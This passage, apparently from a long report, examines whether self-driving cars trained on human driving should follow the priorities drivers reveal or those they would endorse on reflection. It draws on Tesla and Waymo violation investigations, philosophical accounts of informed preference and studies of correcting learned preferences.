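The governments that approved FSD hold the driver responsible for obeying traffic law. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry said the driver is 100% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). But the car was giving the driver the wrong speed limit on Belgian streets.

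Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a man for speeding, and he said he wasn't responsible because he was in a self-driving car (Blyn, 2026, *Police issue warning after man in self-driving car says he wasn't responsible*). His case can't be classified as a failure of priorities or of perception, because he may have chosen the speed, the software may have misread the limit, or he may just have wanted an excuse.

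Selectable driving modes also make rule-breaking harder to interpret. "Assertive" was an early example, and Futurism, which published Landymore's article, has also reported on a Tesla mode that ignores speed limits. When a driver selects such a mode and the car speeds, the speeding reflects her choice and Tesla's decision to offer the mode, so it is not good evidence of what the network learned from other drivers. An engineer who later uses those trips as demonstrations would have to treat them separately.

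### Red lights and oncoming lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by cars using Full Self Driving (FSD). It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic.

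The Teslas' red-light violations don't look much like habits copied from people. The red-light running in the AAA survey involved lights that had just turned red, whereas some of the Teslas appear to have stopped completely and then entered on red. A car that stops has probably registered the signal, but it may then have mistaken another lane's green light for its own. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A general preference for saving time would not explain repeated incidents at one junction, so the signals or layout there are a more likely cause.

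Data from the cars could show whether a violation came from the system's priorities or its perception. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and separately for the signals and markings the system had perceived and the movement it had planned (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The problem is priority if the log shows that the car classified the light as red and planned to go anyway, and perception if it shows that the car classified the light as green.

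The answer may be less clear for a learned planner, because the network that chooses the trajectory need not rely on the same information that appears on the driver's screen. NHTSA also asked about conflicts between the two. Jain (2026), in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*, reports that Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the agency gave it five more weeks to review over 8,000 potential violations.

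A separate investigation has focused on perception from the start, examining how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. NHTSA lists nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal. In March 2026, the agency moved it to the stage required before a recall, as FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reported.

In the most serious stop-sign case, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's data confirms driver assistance was on, but it is unclear whether this was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Without knowing which system was driving and whether it had detected the sign, we can't treat the crash as evidence of a learned habit of rolling through stop signs.

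### School zones

In October 2026, NHTSA said it was evaluating a petition, supported by videos of several incidents, which claims that Tesla's driverless taxis drive too fast in active school zones. About 1,000 vehicles are involved, and the agency had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Because the taxis have no driver, Tesla's software and settings determine their speed.

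Evidence from Australia points towards a perception failure. In a 100-day test of FSD, a researcher writing for the University of Queensland (2026) had to intervene more than 90% of the time at speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. Once, the car kept to the school limit in the evening, when it no longer applied. A system that put speed ahead of children's safety would have had no reason to slow down then. The car seems to have read the number on the sign but misjudged the hours.

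In Tesla's European tests, by contrast, the car passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests. Signs differ between countries, and a car tested outside school hours can pass without determining whether the lower limit applies. Neither result transfers directly to the American taxis, which may run different software.

### Waymo

Waymo's driverless robotaxis have also broken traffic rules. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA began investigating the company in late 2025 because its cars had failed to slow down fully or stop for school buses, and that the NTSB opened a similar probe several months later. The cars' failure to stop could mean that they did not detect the buses' signals, or that they detected them but classified the way as clear.

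On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The cars seem to have entered the closure because they misunderstood the road layout. Going around the patrol cars is harder to classify. Defenders of human-like driving want cars to make an exception to traffic rules to pass a double-parked truck, and a car that mistook the patrol cars for ordinary obstacles might attempt much the same manoeuvre. In that case, the priority would have been reasonable but wrongly applied to a police roadblock.

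## What it means to endorse a priority on reflection

Nearly every driver in Tesla's data rolled through stop signs, and a car trained on their videos apparently learned to do the same. Whether it learned the wrong thing depends partly on whether those drivers would endorse the habit after thinking it over. Philosophers and economists have several accounts of what such endorsement involves, though most of them were writing about free will or welfare rather than machines. These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same person, such as a woman who disapproves of speeding but drives at 110 km/h on a motorway where the limit is 100.

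### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts with conflicts inside a person. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because the person also wants that desire to move her to act. To illustrate the difference, lecture notes from Pomona College use Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

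Frankfurt then compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay off the drug to win, but it loses. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires should win. The driver resembles the unwilling addict if she wants to put caution first but finds herself speeding because she is in a hurry. If she has driven at 110 for ten years without asking herself which should come first, she is closer to the wanton, and she does not yet have an endorsed priority to discover.

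Her disapproval doesn't show which of them she resembles, because she can think speeding is bad in general and still not want to change. It would be more useful to ask whether she wants her wish to arrive early to determine how fast she drives. Nearly a quarter of the drivers in Steinbach and colleagues' survey wanted a speed limiter they could not override, which is better evidence on this question than disapproval is.

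The Pomona notes question why the analysis should stop at the second order, and whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. A driver with strict parents might feel ashamed of doing 103 and wish she didn't want to, yet be more herself when she ignores the shame. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt asked in later articles which higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. That may end the regress, but someone might wholeheartedly embrace being a driver who presses on because she mistakenly thinks it saves her a minute on every trip.

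### What she would want if she knew more

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are those that show in her behaviour, including any that rest on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. Harsanyi wanted moral decisions to rest on true preferences, and he insisted that the final standard must be the person's own wants, not someone else's idea of what is good for her.

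On the assumptions of the worked trip, a driver who values avoiding a death at $10 million speeds if she believes speeding saves her 60 seconds, but would keep to the limit if she knew it saves 33. Her manifest preference is to speed, and her true preference is to keep to the limit. But a driver who values avoiding a death at $5 million would speed either way. Better information therefore doesn't guarantee a more law-abiding choice, and on reflection the second driver might give up her disapproval of speeding rather than the speeding itself.

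Knowing the facts may not change what people do. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), describes an addict who decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, but seldom manages to resist it. If he seems serious, for example because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi treats the decision as his informed preference and disregards the drug-taking. If he decides just as carefully to keep taking the drug, Harsanyi treats that decision as his informed preference. By the same reasoning, a driver who resolves to keep to the speed limit and fits a limiter still has an informed preference for keeping to it, even if she switches the limiter off whenever she is late.

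Harsanyi also sets aside preferences that people profess because they are fashionable, even if they have come to believe in them. Some of the disapproval of speeding in surveys may be of this kind, so his account gives reasons to distrust survey answers as well as the way people drive. Its main practical weakness is that nobody can observe an informed preference. Harsanyi calls it a theoretical construct, and anyone applying the account has to decide which facts are relevant and how much thought is enough.

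A fully informed driver might also want things that would be bad for the real one. If she knew about every patch of ice and what every other driver was about to do, she might happily drive at 130. She would have no use for a speed warning that the real driver might badly need.

In *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), which reprints his 1986 essay on moral realism, Railton agrees that people's actual wants often reflect ignorance or confusion. He imagines an adviser, who is the same person with full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and asks what this adviser would want the ordinary person to want in her actual circumstances, rather than what the adviser would want for herself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents this as a way to avoid the conditional fallacy, which here means overlooking that making someone better informed can change what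 is good for her. For example, the adviser knows that the actual driver gets tired and reacts slowly, and recommends a speed that suits that driver.

For an automated car, the adviser has to consider what she would want the car to do, given its brakes, sensors and blind spots. The speed she would want for it may differ from both the speed that suits the real driver and the speed she would choose for herself.

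### Is there one informed point of view?

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that a single adviser could have all the information she needs. That information includes what different lives are like from the inside, and living one life can prevent a person from appreciating another. For example, a driver who remembers killing a cyclist may be unable to appreciate what driving is like for someone without that memory. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that the adviser must also have some character, which affects how she responds to what she learns. The ordinary person may see no reason to defer to an adviser so unlike herself.

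Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the adviser can't want the ordinary person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. The adviser's advice therefore can't go beyond what she could reliably convey. She could easily convey the 33 seconds, but would find it much harder to convey what it is like to lose a child in a crash.

These objections apply most strongly to attempts to rank whole lives. Choosing between 100 and 110 km/h on one road takes only a few facts, and an ordinary driver can consider them all at once. Even so, a driver who has just met a bereaved family may choose differently from one who has read the same risk as a number, and it is hard to say which of them is better informed.

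### Discarding choices made in error

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, tries to judge welfare from a person's choices, without imagining an ideal self. The analyst records what she chose and under what conditions, such as how the options were presented. One option is unambiguously better than another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, the analyst looks for independent evidence that she misunderstood her options under some conditions, and discards the choices she made under them. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of Americans in Britain who look left before stepping into traffic that comes from the right, a mistake that doesn't show they want to be run over.

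Suppose a driver chooses 110 km/h with an ordinary speedometer but 100 when the display shows minutes per kilometre. Experiments on how people misjudge time savings give independent grounds for discarding the speedometer choices, which leaves 100. An engineer can filter demonstrations in the same way. But suppose the driver also chooses 110 when she is in high spirits and 100 when she is calm. Unless being in high spirits counts as an error, there are no grounds for discarding either choice, and neither speed is unambiguously better.

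In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticise the assumption behind much of this work. They argue that economists picture a rational chooser with consistent preferences inside an error-prone psychological shell, and expect to find those preferences by removing the errors. They find no psychological basis for believing in this inner chooser. Even someone with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control might want different things in different settings. Correct arithmetic doesn't determine how the driver should weigh an enjoyable drive against a small risk, and she might weigh them differently on Friday and on Monday without making a mistake on either day.

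An engineer can accept all this and still correct the driver's belief about the 60 seconds. She only has to assume that the driver would disown a choice based on the wrong number, not that the driver has a complete set of underlying preferences. But she can't claim that the weights left after correcting every known bias are the driver's true weights.

### The same facts in different words

Even when information is correct, the way it is presented can affect people's answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review the evidence in *Constructive Alignment*. In a well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when it was described in terms of survival rather than mortality, although the odds were identical. Answers also change with the order of the questions, and with whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

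The motorway trip can be described accurately in several ways. Driving at 110 saves 33 seconds and adds one chance in 43 million of a death, which raises the risk of death by 46%. For someone who makes the trip 500 times a year for 40 years, it saves about 180 hours and adds about one chance in 2,200 of a death. A safety campaigner would probably quote the 46%, and a campaigner for higher limits would probably quote the one in 43 million. If the driver accepts 110 under one of these descriptions and rejects it under another, she hasn't endorsed either speed yet.

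### Behaviour as evidence

Some writers on AI use these distinctions to argue that machines should not simply aim at the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that behaviour is evidence only about choices people face, so it reveals little about emergencies, where the ordering may matter most. People also choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and lower their expectations to fit bad circumstances. A cyclist who keeps off the main road because drivers pass too close will appear in recordings to prefer the side street. A machine that learned from her trips would treat her avoidance of the main road as a reason to leave the danger there.

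Gabriel thinks informed preferences are better but not enough. Identifying them still requires assumptions that observation can't supply, and a well-informed person who reasons perfectly about how to get what she wants can still want to harm somebody. Gabriel therefore favours aligning machines with moral principles, which can leave room for people's instructions and preferences within limits.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference is only a ranking of options, which people construct from their values and reasons. An engineer who knows the ranking but not the reasons can't tell how to extend it to new situations in a way people would endorse. Suppose two drivers cross a solid line to pass a parked truck, one because the truck won't move and the road is clear, the other because she hates waiting. Their trajectories are identical,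 but at a police roadblock only the second driver's reason would still apply.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using preferences as data about the standards that suit a machine's role. Chatbot developers already do something like this when they ask people whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it. A car's developers could similarly ask whether a manoeuvre is good driving. This makes it easier to use the judgement of people who drive badly, since someone who tailgates can still recognise a safe gap. But a passenger, a taxi company and a cyclist may disagree about what good driving is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to those affected to negotiate the standard.

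They also consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people's values can change without their learning anything. Someone who comes to love speed after a year in a fast car isn't necessarily better or worse informed than before. If we then ask what she would want on reflection, it is unclear whether we mean her earlier or her later self.

### A formal definition and its gaps

Kanwal and Tran choose the later self. They treat a person's preferences as something that changes while she uses a machine, and propose limits on what the machine may do to them. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, is

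D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened over a period, including the machine's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences. θ_T is her preferences at the end of that period. D measures how dissatisfied she is then, looking back, compared with some readily available change. The designer sets ε, the amount of dissatisfaction to tolerate.

Suppose the driver looks back on 20 motorway trips in an automated car and would have preferred a different speed on three of them. D, the share of trips with a speed she objects to, is then 0.15. The car passes if the threshold ε is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.1.

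Kanwal and Tran leave most of the hard questions open. They don't specify the length of the period, how to measure D, which parts of the past count as open to change, or how to combine the driver's passing wants with her lasting values. They describe these choices as normative commitments that need more research.

The definition relies on a driver's judgment of what actually happened, and almost every trip ends safely. A driver may endorse speeding just because nothing went wrong. It would be better to ask her about the car's policy, including the crashes it could have caused.

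The other problem is that she can endorse the trips because of a mistake. Kanwal and Tran set separate limits on how far a machine may shift someone's preferences, and they require that her factual errors not grow on average. They allow the machine to reduce those errors but don't require it. A driver who wrongly believed at the start that speeding saved a minute can still believe it at the end, and her endorsement would count.

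### A usable test

Developers can ask for the judgment of an adequately informed driver, but not for that of an all-knowing adviser. For speeding, the driver needs to know how much time it saves, how it changes the risk, who bears that risk, and what the car can and can't detect. One sign that she knows enough is that further relevant facts no longer change her answer.

Her answer should also stay much the same if she is asked again next week, if the questions come in another order, if the risk is worded differently, and after she has ridden in a car that follows the priority she chose. She may change her mind for a good reason, such as something she learned on the ride. If she can't give any reason for the change, the developer should treat the priority as unsettled. The developer can't settle it by going back to what her driving reveals, because doubts about that evidence are the reason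 for asking her.

Finally, she has to accept the rule for herself. People can sincerely want everyone else to keep to the limit while making an exception for their own driving, and surveys about speeding in general won't detect this. Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism offers a test. Its followers must all obey the same rules, and they judge each exception by what would happen if everyone knew about it. If the driver thinks safe drivers should be free to do 110, she has to allow it for everyone who would claim to be one. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 78% considered themselves safer than other drivers, so her exception would leave the limit binding on few people. An exception for ambulances on duty works better because others can check who qualifies.

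The driver who disapproves of speeding therefore endorses the limit if she would accept a car that holds her to it even when she is late, knowing how little time she loses. She endorses driving at 110 if she would accept every car around her doing the same, even when her own children are in the next lane.

### What one driver may decide for others

Passing this test shows what one person endorses, but it doesn't entitle her to decide how much risk other people face. Gabriel argues more generally that something can be in a person's interest without her having a right to do it. He adds that even someone who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it.

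Harsanyi gives some weight to personal freedom in such cases. Suppose one option would produce total welfare W₁ and another would produce less, W₂, but people also place a value V on being free to choose. He would permit the second option as long as W₂ + V is at least W₁. If a sportier style of cornering barely affects others, V can easily exceed the difference. Passing close to cyclists makes them less safe and comfortable, which lowers W₂, so the driver's freedom would have to be worth more to justify it. If she passes close because she resents cyclists, Harsanyi gives that motive no weight.

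Gabriel also considers a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the commuter, the cyclist or a child on the pavement has a reason to consider the interests of all three. Gabriel thinks people in that position would probably insist on safety and might also want opportunities for human control. That is a reason not to let drivers alone set the ordering, but it doesn't determine whether the car should drive at 100 or 110.

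How far drivers' endorsement of a priority makes it fair to impose on others also depends on the road. On a motorway, nearly everyone at risk of a crash is in a vehicle, so a priority that drivers endorse for everyone has the support of most of the people it endangers. Outside a school, many of the people at risk don't drive, and some are too young to answer a survey.

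## Methods for correcting a learned ordering

Suppose a developer has fitted weights to recorded trips and doubts that the drivers would endorse them. She can't work out which weights to change by recording more trips, because behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors. She needs another input, such as a theory of the mistakes drivers make, or people's answers about how a car should behave. Researchers have tried several such inputs, sometimes in studies of restaurants or social media instead of driving. None of the experiments put a corrected car on a public road.

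### Modelling the mistake

The usual choice model treats bad choices as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced part of the noise with specific errors. The people in their model can have false beliefs. They also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to a person today, so she takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers the $110 (worth $3.44 to her now, against $3.23), but on day 30 she changes her mind and takes the $100.

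Only some people foresee this change of mind. In a simulated town, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. To infer what someone wants, the program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how likely the observed walks would be under each one.

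Evans and colleagues applied a model that includes temptation to a person who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. A model without temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the café was a slip. Their model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought she preferred the café. That isn't a clear majority, but it shows that many people don't simply count visits.

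A driver who speeds most mornings but pays for a limiter she can't override resembles Beth. Trip recordings don't include her purchase, so a developer who uses this method should also look for choices that drivers make in advance.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a similar conflict in people who browse online. Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gains v on average from each item until it has had enough, and each item costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self takes the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. For a user who visits at all, this gives

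net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0, she views five items on average and gains 5. If the platform then offers content that holds her interest longer, raising q to 0.875, she views eight items and gains 8. If it instead offers content that is harder to resist, raising p to 0.75, she also views eight items but gains only 2. A platform that counts items can't distinguish these two changes. Her sessions keep getting longer as p rises to 5/6, but above that she would lose by visiting, so she stops visiting altogether.

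A driver who starts to speed more often may have come to value her time more or become more impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data can help distinguish the two. They also define the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. A developer who adopts that definition has already assumed part of the answer to whether machines should copy the priorities people act on or the ones they endorse. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden also doubt that people have a consistent inner chooser.

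### When the developer assumes the wrong mistake

The motorway example shows how much depends on the choice of error. Three drivers choose 110 km/h where the limit is 100, but their beliefs differ. On the earlier assumptions, their priorities would be as follows.

| What the driver gets wrong | Value she places on avoiding a death | Speed she would choose if she knew the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.2 million | 110 km/h |
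| She overestimates the time saved by two thirds | $10.3 million | 99 km/h |
| She believes the risk is twice as high as it is | $3.1 million | 126 km/h |

A developer who assumes that drivers overestimate the time saved will set the car to 99 km/h. If the driver's real mistake is about risk, this correction makes the estimate of her priorities worse, leaving the car 27 km/h away from the speed she would choose instead of 16 km/h. A car that does 99 km/h may still be better because of the law and the other people on the road, but not because the driver would want it.

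Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrong error models can do this kind of damage more generally. They used simulated people because a real person's true preferences aren't known, so the result couldn't be checked. They gave the simulated people biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, then had a program infer their preferences from their behaviour. When the program treated systematic errors as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

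A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In one simulated traffic scene, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she cares much about speed, so a program can't infer that preference from her driving. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to pass on the right, while one who cares less stays in lane. A program that accounts for their short-sightedness can use this difference to infer how much each cares about speed.

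How accurate does the error model have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that where actions are continuous, as steering and braking are, a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred weights. Their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. They also proved a more encouraging result, which holds if the probabilities of people's actions vary with the weights in a suitably regular way:

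average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × (gap between real and assumed behaviour).

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the weights. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error, so a model of drivers' mistakes is worth improving even if it will never be perfect. Experiments in simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, partly with human players, were consistent with this result. But Hong and colleagues assume that someone with a perfect model of behaviour could identify the weights, so they set aside the problem of separating preferences from errors.

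A developer could learn the errors from data instead of assuming them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this using training demonstrations from people who make the same kinds of mistake as those under study, but somebody must already know what the people in the training set wanted. The simulator study suggested earlier, with known payments for time and crashes, could supply such examples. Mistakes can also fade with experience, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most earlier methods assume a person's behaviour stays the same over time.

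Another option is to ask the demonstrator. If she neglects some feature in her demonstrations, she may not care about it or may not have been paying attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that explains in plain language what it has inferred and requests further demonstrations. A car might tell its owner that she doesn't seem to mind how close she passes to cyclists, and she could then leave a wider gap to correct it. This works only if she can drive the way she wants the car to drive, and many people may not be able to.

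### Asking passengers how the car should drive

Students in a study by Basu and colleagues could demonstrate how they drove, but often wanted a car to drive them differently. After driving a simulated 9.6-mile track, they compared four styles as passengers: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving. They scored each style for defensiveness using measures such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed at junctions.

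Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. The style they preferred was closely correlated with the style they believed was theirs (0.86), which was only loosely correlated with how they actually drove (0.40). Depending on the task, 46–67% failed to identify their own driving. If a developer asked, the students would probably say the car should drive like them, but many would probably not recognise their own style in a car that copied their trips.

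The correction is also more complicated than making every car more cautious. The preference for defensive driving was statistically clear on only two of the tasks. On another, in which a slow car ahead forced a lane change, the students on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. One student complained that the car left too much room, unaware that it was a replay. The main test also treated each student's ratings on different tasks as independent evidence, so with 15 students the overall result is less certain than it looks.

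To use such ratings, a developer would adjust the weights until the car drove in the preferred style. Basu and colleagues didn't do this. The students in their study chose the best of four styles, and may have wanted one that wasn't offered. The defensiveness score also doesn't measure compliance with speed limits, so it can show that passengers want more weight on following distance, but not whether they want the law to rank above saving time.

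Some of the preference for caution may reflect distrust of the technology. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports a survey in which most people wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Respondents with at least some trust in self-driving cars expected a car that drove much as they did. If trust grows with experience, an ordering based on today's answers may soon seem too cautious to the people who gave them. But the people who trust the cars may simply have different tastes. Asking the same passengers again after some months of riding could distinguish these explanations.

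### Judging videos of driving

People can also judge a manoeuvre without having driven it or sat in the car. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated 92 traffic scenarios at the self-driving company Motional, with several ways of driving through each. They showed pairs of videos to 65 people and asked which car drove more reasonably. Participants needed at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had to pass a test. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

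Helou and colleagues scored every trajectory on 14 rules and compared several ways of predicting the majority's choices. One was logistic regression, which learns a weight for each rule:

P(judges prefer x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ w_r · (r(x) − r(y)))).

This is the choice formula used for recorded trips, with two trajectories to choose from, but the weights now describe what people approve of when they watch.

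The learned weights predicted 79% of the choices. A rulebook that experts wrote without seeing the data also predicted 79% of the pairs it could rank. A random forest, which is more complex and harder to interpret, reached 82%. The typical judge agreed with the overall verdict only 84% of the time, so 100% would not be a sensible target.

The rulebook, logistic regression and the random forest had similar accuracy, but they differed in an important way. In one scenario the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 judges thought hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook gave the same answer because it puts pedestrians first, while the other two models gave the opposite answer. The judges' priority was right, but it was lost when the weights were fitted to all their answers. A developer can prevent this by fixing the most important rules in place before learning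 the rest.

The judges also sometimes disagreed with the strict order. In one pair, a car either strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road or passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranks keeping to the correct side above clearance from other vehicles, but all 14 judges preferred the slight straying. Here people put a safety margin above a traffic rule, the reverse of what they do when they tailgate to keep up their speed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. In the same data, the rulebook appeared to require too much distance from pedestrians on the pavement and, at higher speeds, too little from those on the road.

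Chang and colleagues used these judgements for the test described earlier, in which reordering the rule groups for each scenario raised agreement from about 81% to 86%. Each scenario had only about 18 judged pairs, while the four lower groups could be arranged in 24 ways, so part of that gain probably comes from fitting the quirks of those pairs. The pedestrian case suggests a better way to handle context, which is to have the rules distinguish a gap the car closed from one a pedestrian closed. A single ordering might then work for both.

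Neither study can show how people rank speed against the law. The videos contain no stop signs, traffic lights or bicycles, and Helou and colleagues acknowledge that viewers find speed hard to judge in a simulation. Chang and colleagues left progress out of the comparison because of data limitations, and assumed that it belongs near the bottom of the ordering. A suitable test would show a car rolling through an empty junction and the same car stopping fully, with the seconds lost by stopping shown on screen.

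### Prompting people to reflect first

A judge who watches two short videos may give an answer that she would withdraw after a little thought. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a method meant to prompt people to reflect while they are giving their judgements. A person first comments on a few varied examples of a machine's behaviour. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the experiments, guesses which features matter to her and suggests others she might have overlooked. She explains why these do or don't matter, and can revise her earlier comments. The program then asks her about the example it classifies with the least confidence. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and classifies new behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable to her.

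Blair and colleagues tested the method on 30 people from the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one judged whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. The other nine judged dilemmas in which an automated car could stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals. After the reflective dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, everyone labelled 50 new cases. For comparison, the same kind of language model also made predictions from examples and explanations without the dialogue.

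| Way of predicting a person's labels | Apple picking | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

With two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time. Reflection improved the language model's predictions in both studies, but the car study had nine participants, so the gain there could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Ordinary training on 30 labels did much better on the car dilemmas, where participants agreed with each other more and eight of the nine considered both the number of casualties and whether people had obeyed traffic rules. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree and a developer can ask each of them only a few questions.

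The higher accuracy could mean that the dialogue helped people express views they already held, that it changed those views, or both. Everyone labelled the test cases after the conversation, so if it changed their views, a model given the conversation could predict their labels more easily. In interviews, several participants said that the suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. Some of those revisions may be what reflection should produce, and others may be deference to a fluent machine. An experiment could separate the explanations by having some people label the cases without any dialogue, and by having everyone label them again a week later.

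### Ranking by what people say they want

Social media companies have long had to choose between revealed and stated priorities. Most rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when posts are ranked by stated preferences instead. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown to each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

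The algorithm did little to satisfy those wishes. Users rated its selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent posts, and rated its political posts 0.18 lower. It also selected more posts that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more that attacked the user's political opponents (by 0.24).

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts out of about 20, breaking ties at random. The resulting feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

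Most of the drop in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the user's own side, which people had asked to see less of. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feeds became less partisan mainly because they contained fewer posts from the user's opponents.

The same thing could happen with a car. Passengers might ask for gentler braking and more distance from lorries, both of which benefit them, and never mention the gap the car leaves for cyclists. A developer who followed their answers would get a more cautious car that was no safer for the people outside it.

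Milli and colleagues reduced the problem with a small change to the simulated feed. When two posts had the same score, they put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This ordering ranks the user's wishes strictly above low hostility. The change greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. Because there were only three possible scores, ties were common and the hostility rule often applied. If users had rated posts from 0 to 100, ties would have been rare and the rule would hardly have mattered.

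The simulation drew on only about 20 posts per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. Nobody used the new feeds, so the simulation could not test whether people would keep reading them or whether writers would change what they posted to suit the new ranking.

### Does the ordering change, or only the predictions?

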